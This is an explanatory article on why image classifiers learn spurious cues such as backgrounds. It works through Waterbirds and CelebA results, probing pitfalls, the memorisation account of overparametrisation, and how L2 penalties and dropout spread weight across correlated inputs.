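# Overparametrisation and regularisation as causes of neural networks learning signals beyond the intended task

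## What it means for a network to learn more than its task

An artificial neural network is a program controlled by many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The examples give the correct labels but no method for reaching them, so the network can learn information that its designers did not intend. A bird classifier may depend on the scenery behind the bird, and a gender classifier may carry information about race. Researchers disagree about why this happens. Two of the proposed causes are engineering choices: the large size of modern networks, and regularisation, the set of techniques that steer training towards some solutions rather than others.

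The usual example is a set of bird images called Waterbirds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another, showing either water (ocean and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The bird is the core feature, which the network is meant to use to solve the task, while the background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

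The same team used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with nothing pasted into them. The task is to classify hair colour, and the spurious feature is gender. Each combination of hair colour and gender forms a group, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of training images in each.

| Dataset | Group | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 |
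| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| CelebA | Non-blonde woman | 71,629 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 |
| CelebA | Blonde woman | 22,880 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images right, or 95%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect the problem. Worst-group error, the error rate on whichever group the model handles worst, is a better measure, and it would be 100% for this classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way and got 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, though the CelebA test set has just 180 blond men, so a change of two correct answers moves that group's accuracy by about a point. Waterbirds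 is artificial and small, but researchers still test on it. For example, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses it and also tries training without the two exceptional groups.

"The ordinary way" here means standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the labels. Reweighted training instead divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that every group counts equally. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

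### Four kinds of extra signal

An extra signal is any information a network learns that the intended task does not require, whether or not it correlates with the label. The definition depends on what the people who set the task intended, because nothing in the loss requires a bird classifier to use the bird rather than the background.

The best-studied signals beyond the intended task are spurious features, such as the background, which help on most of the training data and mislead on the rest. Networks can also learn attributes that are unrelated to the label and don't help with the task. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) recovered people's race from a gender classifier's internal representations 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. This raises a privacy concern, even though the classifier can still predict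 gender well.

Networks also memorise individual examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The only thing left to learn was which picture had which label. A small version of the Inception image network still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but only 9.78% on new ones, which is chance level. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels.

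Finally, someone may plant a pattern in the data. An attacker might add a small mark to some images, hoping the network will later respond to it. Experimenters plant patterns so that they know exactly what was added and how often. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) uses a version of Color-MNIST containing handwritten zeros and ones, in which most zeros are blue and most ones are red. Planted patterns overlap with the other kinds, since one that correlates with the label acts as a spurious feature and one scattered at random acts as an unrelated attribute. They still form a separate category because the experimenter controls their strength.

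### Encoded and used

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A signal is encoded if it can be read from those activations. It is used if changing it changes the output. Much confusion in this field comes from treating evidence that a signal is encoded as evidence that it is used.

The standard test of whether a network encodes a property is a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how researchers freeze the trained network, run examples through it, record the activations at some layer, and train a small separate classifier to predict the property from them. If the probe does well on new examples, the layer encodes the property. The probe has to be small because a powerful one can memorise its training data, so that its accuracy reflects its own capacity rather than what the network encodes. Hewitt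 and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, check for this by also training the probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy on the two tasks.

High probing accuracy is weak evidence that a network uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe still read tense from one of the resulting models with 82.8% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When the same model was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%. Most of this information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers representing words, which the team had taken from earlier training on other text. In a comparison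 on the full training set, starting from random embeddings instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, so some of the encoding arose during training on a task with no evident need for it.

A probe also needs an untrained network as its baseline, rather than chance. An untrained network applies a fixed random transformation to its input, which preserves more information than one might expect. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), random, untrained layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of a large letter built out of copies of a small one. From an untrained AlexNet, an older image network, their probe could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, with chance at 4.3%. They then trained the network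 to recognise one of the two. Accuracy for that letter rose, while accuracy for the other fell below its untrained level but stayed above chance. Comparing the trained network only with chance would suggest that training had taught it the irrelevant letter, when training had actually removed some of the information about that letter.

The same holds for current language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features in Mistral 7B that scored 0.844 on the trained model and 0.679 on a copy with random weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. So the measure of what a network has learned about a property is how far its score exceeds that of an untrained copy. Comparing the gender classifier above with guessing doesn't show how much of the 62% came from training.

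Last-layer retraining can help answer a related question, whether a network failed to learn the core feature or learned it but gave it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took networks from standard training, discarded only the final layer, and refitted that layer on held-out images in which all the groups were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. (Their starting figure for Waterbirds is well above the 60.0% in the earlier work, which suggests how far this measure depends on the training recipe.) They also tested Waterbirds networks on images of birds against plain grey. One network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with backgrounds present and 93.7% without them. For another, whose training set contained no exceptions,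 it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Evidently these networks could recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background when it was present.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet before they saw Waterbirds, so they may have started with good bird features. But Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks trained from scratch on images that pair an easy digit, as the spurious feature, with a harder picture, as the core feature. The exception was the hardest pairing, where they could not read the core feature well because the digit predicted the label perfectly and the core feature was a photograph of a car or truck. A poor result from last-layer retraining is harder to interpret than a good one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last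 layer, and they got better worst-group accuracy by using features from every layer.

For use, the most direct test is to swap one feature while holding the other fixed. Bombari and Mondelli turn this into a formula. Write *x* for the core feature, *y* for the spurious feature, *g* for the true label and *f* for the network's output. Keep *y*, replace *x* with an unrelated core feature *x̃* drawn at random, and compute

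C = Cov( *f*(*x̃*, *y*), *g* ),

the covariance between the output on the altered input and the label of the original. Suppose the original shows a boat on blue water and the altered version a truck on the same water. If the output still leans towards "boat", only the water can be responsible. A network that ignores *y* has C = 0. Worst-group error is a blunter instrument for the same job, since a small group may do badly because the network relies on the background, or merely because its images are harder. The grey-background test helps to separate the two.

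### Capacity and regularisation

Capacity is, roughly, how flexibly a family of models can fit arbitrary data. Parameter count is the usual proxy for capacity, but not always a good one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the family of curves sin(α*x*), which has a single parameter but infinite capacity by the standard measure. In neural networks, though, capacity tends to increase with size.

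A network is overparametrised when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example exactly. This depends on the dataset as well as the network, so the same network can be overparametrised for five thousand images and not for fifty million. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labelling of *n* examples with *d* input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 as they prepared it, that is about 102,000 weights, and the smallest network they tested had 1.2 million.

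People also say, more loosely, that a network has more capacity than the problem needs. Telling gulls from sparrows presumably takes far less capacity than memorising 4,795 pictures, so a network could have enough to learn both the bird and the background without being able to memorise every image. It is easy to confuse these two senses when arguing about spare capacity. Training also can't reach everything an architecture could express, and what it can reach is called the network's effective capacity. The random-label experiment shows that effective capacity can be very large too.

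Regularisation is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Explicit regularisation is the kind an engineer adds. An L2 penalty discourages large weights by adding λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Statisticians call it ridge and engineers call it weight decay; the two are equivalent under plain gradient descent but differ under some other optimisers. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units or inputs at each training step. Explicit regularisation can reduce effective capacity without removing parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on the random CIFAR-10 labels it had fitted without it. But networks do not depend on explicit regularisation to work on new data. With weight decay and image augmentation (training on randomly cropped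 copies) both off, their small Inception network still classified 85.8% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 89.1% with both on.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, partly determines which of the many solutions that fit the training data the network reaches. This is called implicit regularisation. Take a linear model with two weights and one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. Any pair with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (5, 0). Gradient descent started from zero can only add multiples of the example's inputs to the weights, so it moves along the line through (1, 2) and stops at that point. The squares of these weights sum to 5, compared with 25 for (5, 0). Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for linear models. When gradient descent starts from zero, the weights remain a combination of the training inputs. Only one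 such combination fits every label, and it is the solution with the smallest sum of squares.

Small weights do not guarantee good performance. On handwritten digits, the same authors found that a preprocessing step halved the error of the smallest-norm solution while raising its norm from about 220 to 390. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue more generally that no theorem links an individual model's simplicity, whether measured by the size of its weights or in other ways, to success on new data. A preference for small weights also does not distinguish a weight on the bird from a weight on the background.

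### The competing explanations

The capacity claim is that a network with spare capacity can follow the spurious feature on most examples and memorise the exceptions. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) makes this claim for reweighted training. The regularisation claim is that methods such as an L2 penalty or dropout favour carrying information along several parallel routes, because this lowers the penalty or the risk of losing the information, and that some of those routes use unintended signals. One opposing view is that extra width and dropout mostly produce more copies of signals the network has already learned. Another is that the data and the course of training determine what else a network learns, mainly through how easy each signal is to learn and how well it predicts the label.

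## The view that spare capacity lets a network take the wrong cue and memorise the exceptions

The case against spare capacity goes back to a 2020 paper on overparametrisation by Sagawa and colleagues. Researchers already knew that giving rare groups more weight in training helped strongly regularised networks but did little for ordinary networks that could fit every training example. This suggested that capacity might be a cause, so Sagawa and colleagues tested the idea by varying the size of the model.

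Suppose a model too small to fit every training example classifies Waterbirds images by background alone. It gets 95% of them right, but reweighted training gives each of the four groups equal weight, and the model is wrong on two of the four groups. Its weighted error is therefore 50%, no better than guessing. Using the bird gives a lower loss because the bird is informative in every group, even if it is sometimes hard to make out. So reweighted training pushes a small model towards the bird, which is the core feature.

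A large model can fit every training image whichever feature it uses. It can use the background for most images and memorise the 240 exceptions, or use the bird and memorise the images in which the bird is hard to recognise. Memorising an image here means fitting it through details peculiar to that image, such as an odd patch of foliage, which don't help with new images. Both solutions bring the training loss close to zero, so implicit regularisation determines which one the model learns. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesise that it favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. If so, the model will use the background when the background is easy to read and the bird is misleading in more than 240 of the 4,795 training images.

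### What happened as the models grew

For CelebA, the team trained a small image network, ResNet-10, at widths from 1 to 96; a wider network has more units in each layer. For Waterbirds, they used a simpler model. They passed each image through a fixed ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, multiplied its output by a random matrix and set the negative results to zero. They trained only a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the resulting numbers, called random features. They varied the model's size by changing the number of random features from 1 to 10,000. They used the same kind of model on synthetic data. The table gives the worst-group test errors.

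| Data | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | Standard training, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

The models with the lowest worst-group test error were small and did not fit all their training data. The narrowest CelebA network got 12.4% of its worst training group wrong, and the best Waterbirds model, which had 90 random features, got 17.7% wrong. The large models fitted every training example but still did badly on new examples from the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land. Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone choosing by that measure alone would have picked the largest model.

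The last column limits the claim considerably, because under standard training the worst-group error was high at every model size, including sizes far too small to memorise the exceptions. This is expected because the exceptions are too few to affect the average loss much, and even a small model lowers its loss by using the background. Model size made a difference only after reweighting, which raised the loss of small models that relied on the background. On Waterbirds, reweighting barely helped the large models, whose worst-group error was 42.4% at best with it and about 44% without it.

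The Waterbirds experiment also gave models of every size the same ResNet-18 image features, so its result concerns which signals a classifier uses and cannot show that larger networks encode more of them. Only the CelebA experiment let the network's features change with its size. These models had little or no L2 penalty, and a strong penalty changes the results for the large ones. Three datasets also cannot establish what happens to other networks as they grow, which later studies have tested directly.

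### Two conditions on the data

The synthetic data allowed control over properties that could not be controlled in photographs. Each example has a label *y* and a spurious attribute *a*, both either +1 or −1. In the majority groups *a* equals *y*, and in the minority groups *a* equals −*y*. Each input has 200 numbers. The 100 core features each equal *y* plus noise with variance 100, and the 100 spurious features each equal *a* plus noise with variance 1. There are 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups.

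Large models did very well on new majority examples and badly on new minority ones. Since the groups differ only in whether *a* matches *y*, the models must have been using the spurious features. The team confirmed this by removing the signal from those features, leaving only noise centred on zero. Increasing model size then no longer raised the worst-group error, which was lowest for a large model.

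Increasing model size hurt worst-group error only when the majority fraction and the informativeness of the spurious feature relative to the core feature were both high enough. When the groups were equal in size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small model, and the harm from size grew as the majority fraction rose. Sagawa and colleagues measure relative informativeness by dividing the core noise variance by the spurious noise variance, a ratio of 100 in their default setting. When they varied this ratio by changing the noise in the spurious features, small models had a lower worst-group error than large ones only at ratios of 1 or more. In every setting they tried, average error fell as model size increased.

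### A worked count

The synthetic settings are simple enough that we can count the examples each solution would have to memorise. The following example illustrates the hypothesis and is not a result from the paper.

A single core feature is nearly useless because its mean is ±1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging all 100 features reduces the standard deviation to 10/√100 = 1. An ideal core rule takes the sign of this average, so it is wrong when noise pushes the average more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction. This happens with probability Φ(−1) ≈ 15.9%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or for about 476 examples in a training set of 3,000.

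The average of the spurious features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign almost always reveals *a*. A rule that answers with *a* is right on every majority example and wrong on all 300 minority examples. This leaves 176 fewer examples to memorise than the core rule does, so a large model should use it according to the "fewest examples" hypothesis. If the minority made up more than 15.9% of the data, the core rule would leave fewer examples to memorise.

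A real model can, however, combine the two features, and a mixture does better than either alone. By Bayes' rule, the most accurate combination adds ½ ln(majority share / minority share) to the core average when *a* is +1, and subtracts it when *a* is −1. At 90% majority this term is about 1.1. The combined rule misclassifies about 48 majority examples and 162 minority ones, 210 in all. It also gets 54% of new minority examples wrong, close to the 55% or so at which the large models levelled off, whereas a purely spurious rule would get nearly all of them wrong. The match may be partly luck, since training does not minimise this count directly, but it suggests that the large models were mixing the two features. If so, the weight on the spurious attribute declines smoothly as the groups become more equal, with no sudden change at 84%, and reaches zero at 50%.

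The same calculation explains why small models fail under standard training. Minimising average error favours this mixture whether or not the model can memorise anything.

### The theorem

To prove that the mechanism can work as described, Sagawa and colleagues moved to a linear model in which memorisation has a precise meaning. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and *N* noise features:

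*x*_core = *y* + noise of variance σ²_core

*x*_spu = *a* + noise of variance σ²_spu

*x*_noise = *N* independent random numbers, each with variance σ²_noise / *N*

The noise features carry no information about the label, but they identify the individual example. When *N* is very large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights therefore changes the model's output on that example and practically no other.

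The squared length of each noise vector is about σ²_noise, so shifting the output on one example by *c* requires adding about *c*/σ²_noise times that example's noise vector to the weights. This adds about *c*²/σ²_noise to the sum of squared weights, which therefore grows in proportion to the number of examples memorised.

Training supplies the pressure to keep that cost down. Once a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, logistic regression with a vanishing L2 penalty converges to the max-margin classifier, the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Gradient descent with no penalty ends up pointing in the same direction if it runs long enough. Up to scale, this classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights that satisfies

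*y*(*w*·*x*) ≥ 1 for every training example.

The proof uses a solution with a small norm that puts a weight of 1.3125 on the spurious feature and none on the core feature. Under the theorem's assumptions, the spurious feature stays within 0.2 of *a* throughout the training set, so every majority example scores at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 and needs no memorising. A minority example can score as low as −1.2 × 1.3125 = −1.575, and memorising it adds about 2.61, which brings it just above 1. The solution's squared norm is roughly 1.7 + 6.8*n*_min/σ²_noise, where *n*_min is the number of minority examples. A solution that ignores the spurious feature must memorise a fixed fraction of the entire training set. When σ²_core is 1, that fraction is at least about 16%, for the same reason as in the count above.

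Comparing the two pure solutions is not enough, because the max-margin classifier may mix the features. The proof therefore uses the smaller of the two solutions' norms as an upper bound on the max-margin classifier's norm. Under this bound, the classifier can memorise at most one in 200 majority examples, so it has to put substantial weight on the spurious feature. Its worst-group error is then at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. With no noise features and enough data, the reweighted model puts almost no weight on the spurious feature and has a worst-group error below 1/4.

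The assumptions are extreme. The result needs at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example and at least 100 minority examples, which implies a training set of more than 200,000. The ratio in Waterbirds is about 19 to 1. The core feature must have a noise variance of at least 1, while the spurious feature's can be at most 1/(16 ln(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples, or about 0.004 with 200,000 of them. There is also an upper limit on σ²_noise, which ensures that memorising requires large weights. The theorem compares a model with no noise features to one with a very large number, without tracing what happens in between. It shows that the mechanism is possible, but the evidence that it operates under milder conditions has to come from the experiments. The paper also notes that a spurious feature need not be less noisy than the core feature. The core feature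 might instead be perfectly accurate but so complicated that a solution using it needs large weights.

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) extends the result beyond the max-margin classifier. In its model, the data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, and the spurious feature relates differently to the label in each. The paper proves that for any sample sizes above 65, there are settings in which every linear learning rule that separates the training data, even by a tiny margin, almost certainly has an error of at least 50% in some environment. A good classifier that separates the data exists in these settings, but the data are not enough to distinguish it from the bad ones.

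In the same settings a two-stage method succeeds. It trains one classifier per environment on half the data, then combines their outputs using two weights, chosen on the other half to make the combined classifier treat the environments similarly. With only two weights to fit, the second stage has almost no room to memorise. Wald and colleagues also tried this on Waterbirds with random features, adding a penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed positives across backgrounds. In a single-stage model the penalty stopped working at around 1,000 features, when the model could fit every training image. In the two-stage version it narrowed the gap between backgrounds by 20% on average, regardless of model size. The theorem proves only that bad settings exist, and it covers only linear models, but it shows that fitting every example can be a problem even without the "fewest examples" hypothesis.

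### Why discarding data worked when reweighting did not

The max-margin condition explains why reweighting fails in large models. It requires each example to score at least 1, whatever its group's weight. Once the model can satisfy the condition for every example, reweighted and standard training converge toward the same classifier.

This strictly holds only in the limit of long training with logistic loss. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase, when the loss weights still have an effect. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error* (2024) studies classifiers that use weights differently, so that adjustment weights influence the solution even when it fits every example, and finds that they trade accuracy for robustness.

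Subsampling instead changes the data, by randomly discarding examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. The network is then trained in the ordinary way. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 images per group, 224 in total, and on CelebA 3.4% of the training set. The background now indicates the wrong class for half of the remaining Waterbirds images, so a solution that uses the background has to memorise that half. In the worked example, subsampling would leave 600 examples, of which the spurious rule gets 300 wrong and the core rule about 95.

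On all three datasets, Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models now had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. A large CelebA network trained this way, with more than 96% of the data discarded, had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network with reweighting. Their average errors were about the same (11.1% and 11.3%). This is probably the paper's best evidence for the memorisation account, which predicts a result that would otherwise be very surprising.

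Another account makes the same prediction. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that the max-margin classifier depends on the most extreme examples of each class. The extremes of a larger group tend to lie further from the mean. With normally distributed data, the highest of 3,498 draws is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 56 about 2.3. This difference tilts the classifier towards the spurious feature, and subsampling the groups to equal size removes it. The theory also implies that subsampling should make no difference if the data have a hard boundary, as a uniform distribution does, because a larger group then reaches no further than a smaller one.

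To test whether this matters outside theory, they compressed the 2,048 final-layer features of a ResNet-50 to four. Refitting the last layer on subsampled data raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63% to 88% with all the features, and from 66% to 89% with only four. On CelebA, it rose from 36% to 83% and from 40% to 83%, respectively. A linear classifier with four inputs can hardly memorise hundreds of exceptions, so subsampling cannot have helped here by preventing memorisation. This weakens the capacity claim less than it might seem, because the starting point was standard training, which does badly at every model size. But a gain from subsampling is not by itself a sign that the model had been memorising.

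Subsampling also has drawbacks that depend on what is being balanced. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) examines subsampling to balance the classes, which needs no knowledge of the groups. This lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, because discarding landbirds also discards some of the few landbirds on water, but it can help on CelebA, where the majority class contains no small group. The paper also reports that worst-group accuracy collapses during long training when the rarer class is given more weight or sampled more often. It attributes the collapse to overfitting the minority group within that class, which is close to what the capacity claim would predict.

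*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reaches the opposite ranking for last-layer retraining with classes of unequal size. Discarding data leaves fewer examples per parameter, which makes the model more overparametrised, and in this analysis it produces much higher error in both classes than a well-chosen weighting. The gap widens as the imbalance grows. The two results are compatible because this analysis has no spurious feature, so subsampling loses data without the benefit of reducing the model's reliance on one.

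### Looking for the memorised examples

Sagawa and colleagues used the gap between training and test error to infer that models had memorised photographs. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, measured memorisation for individual images. They scored each image by how much more confident a model is in the right label when the image is in the training set than when it is left out. They approximated this score because retraining without each image in turn would take too long. In a model given standard training on Waterbirds, images in the minority groups had higher scores than images in the majority groups, as they should if the model memorises the exceptions.

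They also ran a simulation in which the spurious feature matched the label in 90% of examples and was easier to learn than the core feature. Without noise features, standard training first picked up the spurious feature, then shifted to the core feature to fit the exceptions, and the model did well on new minority examples. With noise features, the model memorised the exceptions instead of shifting. Removing the noise features was therefore enough to fix standard training here, whereas small models in the 2020 experiments did badly without reweighting. The difference is probably due to the accuracy of the core feature. In the simulation, the core feature alone could fit every example, so the remaining errors kept pushing the model towards it. In the 2020 synthetic data, it was wrong 16% of the time, and a model that could not memorise still did best on average by also using the spurious feature.

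You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for where a network stores its exceptions. In a ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on Waterbirds, they set to zero the one, two or three channels (groups of units that detect the same pattern) with the largest gradients for a given group. Training accuracy shifted by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups, and by at most 2.15 in the majority groups. The larger figure corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. This difference could arise without memorisation, because groups with middling accuracy probably have more images close to the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance would move them more. But disturbing these channels lowered minority accuracy on training images while leaving it fairly stable on new ones, as one would expect if the channels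 held memorised examples.

In their figures, a network of this kind correctly classified 47.8% of landbirds on water in training and 35.7% in testing. Memorisation could account for the 12-point gap, but it doesn't explain why the network got more than half of these birds wrong even in images it had trained on.

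## The view that regularisation spreads reliance over parallel cues

A model can learn to rely on the background without memorising anything. If training penalises large weights, this can happen even in a model with two weights, unlimited data and a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. Splitting a prediction between two cues that usually agree incurs a smaller penalty than basing it entirely on one.

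### An L2 penalty with two inputs

Take a linear model with a core input and a spurious input, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Two signals that take the values +1 and −1 equally often have this correlation if they agree 95% of the time, which is how often bird and background agree in Waterbirds. The label equals the core input, so the spurious input adds no information. Training minimises

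E[(*x*_core − *w*_core *x*_core − *w*_spu *x*_spu)²] + λ(*w*_core² + *w*_spu²).

Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives two equations:

(1 + λ) *w*_core + 0.9 *w*_spu = 1

0.9 *w*_core + (1 + λ) *w*_spu = 0.9

Their solution is *w*_core = (0.19 + λ)/*D* and *w*_spu = 0.9λ/*D*, where *D* = (1 + λ)² − 0.81.

| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious share of total weight |
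|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 23.7% |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 43.1% |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 46.9% |

The model ignores the spurious input when there is no penalty, but any positive penalty, however small, makes it give that input some weight. Moving a small amount of weight, ε, from the core input to the spurious one raises the squared error by only 0.2ε², because the two inputs are nearly interchangeable, while the penalty falls by about 2λε. For small enough ε, the drop in the penalty outweighs the rise in error, so the total loss falls.

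As the penalty grows, the spurious weight rises to a peak of about 0.31, at λ ≈ 0.44, and then falls. Its share of the total keeps rising towards 47.4%. To see why, think of the inputs in terms of their sum and their difference. They mostly move together, so the sum varies a lot and the difference very little. Measured along directions of unit length, the variances are 1.9 and 0.1. A ridge penalty multiplies the model's weight along each of these directions by

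variance / (variance + λ),

a formula that appears in *Avoiding The Double Descent Phenomenon of Random Feature Models Using Hybrid Regularization* (2020). At λ = 0.1 the model keeps 95% of its weight on the sum but only 50% on the difference. Only the difference tells the two cues apart, so as the penalty removes it, the two weights become more equal and the spurious one rises. Once the difference has almost gone, the penalty mainly shrinks the sum, and both weights fall together.

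Whether raising the penalty from 1 to 10 increases reliance on the spurious cue therefore depends on the measure. The covariance C equals 0.9 times the spurious weight here, so it falls from 0.25 to 0.07. But a classifier uses only the sign of the output, which stays the same if both weights shrink by the same factor, so the spurious cue's share matters more. At λ = 1, the output is 0.66 when both cues equal 1, but when the core cue is 1 and the spurious cue is −1, it is only 0.09, which still has the right sign but is small enough that a little noise could flip it.

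The penalty would instead favour the spurious cue if that cue had larger values. If we record it in units that make its values ten times as large, the model needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, and the squared-weight penalty on that effect falls to a hundredth. At λ = 1, a change of one standard deviation in the core input then moves the output by 0.17, while a change of one standard deviation in the spurious input moves it by 0.74. In a photograph of a bird, a background that fills most of the image may have the same advantage over the bird.

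This spreading comes from squaring the weights, so not all regularisation causes it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts the L2 penalty, which favours spreading weight evenly over many features, with the L1 penalty (the sum of the absolute weights), which concentrates it on a few. In the two-input example, moving weight from the core input to the spurious one leaves the L1 penalty unchanged and adds error, so the spurious weight stays at zero however strong the penalty is.

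If the two inputs were uncorrelated, the spurious weight would stay at zero even with an L2 penalty. The calculation therefore applies to spurious features such as the background, but not to attributes unrelated to the label. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related result for ridge regression with many inputs.

### Dropout as a penalty on weights

Dropout on the inputs of a linear model leads to almost the same formula. It sets each input *x*ᵢ to zero with probability *q* and multiplies the remaining inputs by 1/(1 − *q*), which adds noise to the model's output without changing its mean. The random factor on each input has variance *q*/(1 − *q*), so input *i* adds *w*ᵢ²*x*ᵢ² · *q*/(1 − *q*) to the variance of the output. These contributions add up because the inputs drop out independently.

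The expected squared error of a noisy output is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Averaged over the data, the loss under dropout is therefore the ordinary loss plus

*q*/(1 − *q*) · Σᵢ *w*ᵢ² E[*x*ᵢ²].

*Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization* (2024) traces this link between dropout and L2 regularisation to a 2014 paper.

Suppose two identical cues, each with a mean square of 1, share a total weight of 1. If one cue carries all the weight, the penalty is *q*/(1 − *q*). If each carries half, the penalty is half as large, because the squared weights sum to ¼ + ¼. Splitting the weight evenly over *k* identical cues reduces the penalty to 1/*k* of the original. Intuitively, a model that relies on one cue loses its whole prediction when that cue drops out, while a model that splits its weight over two usually loses only half.

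When every input has a mean square of 1, dropout at rate *q* is the same as an L2 penalty with λ = *q*/(1 − *q*), so the table also describes dropout. The penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 correspond to drop rates of about 9%, 50% and 91%. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced dropout, dropped inputs at a rate of 20%, which would give the spurious cue in the example 34% of the weight.

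The two methods differ when inputs have different scales. The factor E[*x*ᵢ²] increases the dropout penalty for a cue with larger values, so the tenfold rescaling above would give the spurious cue no advantage.

### When dropout shares and when it concentrates

The formula is exact only for squared loss, but classifiers usually use logistic loss. For linear models with logistic loss, Helmbold and Long (2015) found in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that the exact penalty depends on whether the features agree. Suppose dropout removes half of the inputs, two features are both positive, and one already has a positive weight. Raising the other's weight from zero then lowers the penalty, so dropout encourages the model to base its prediction on both features.

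However, if the two features push the output in opposite directions on even one kind of example, the penalty grows without limit as both weights increase in proportion. On Waterbirds, a model that used both bird and background would face this conflict in the 240 exceptions. Dropout would encourage the model to spread its reliance over both cues on the other 4,555 images, but the exceptions would make it discourage large weights on both. The theorems do not show which effect would be stronger on a real dataset.

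Dropout also penalises rare features very little. If all other weights are zero, the penalty on a single weight never exceeds *q* ln 2 times the fraction of examples in which its feature is nonzero, however large the weight becomes. At a drop rate *q* of 50%, this limit is 0.35 for a feature present in every example and 0.0035 for one present in 1% of them. An L2 penalty would be the same for two weights of equal size, regardless of how often their features appear. Dropout's leniency towards rare features may suit document classification, where a rare word can be very informative, but it would apply equally to a rare watermark.

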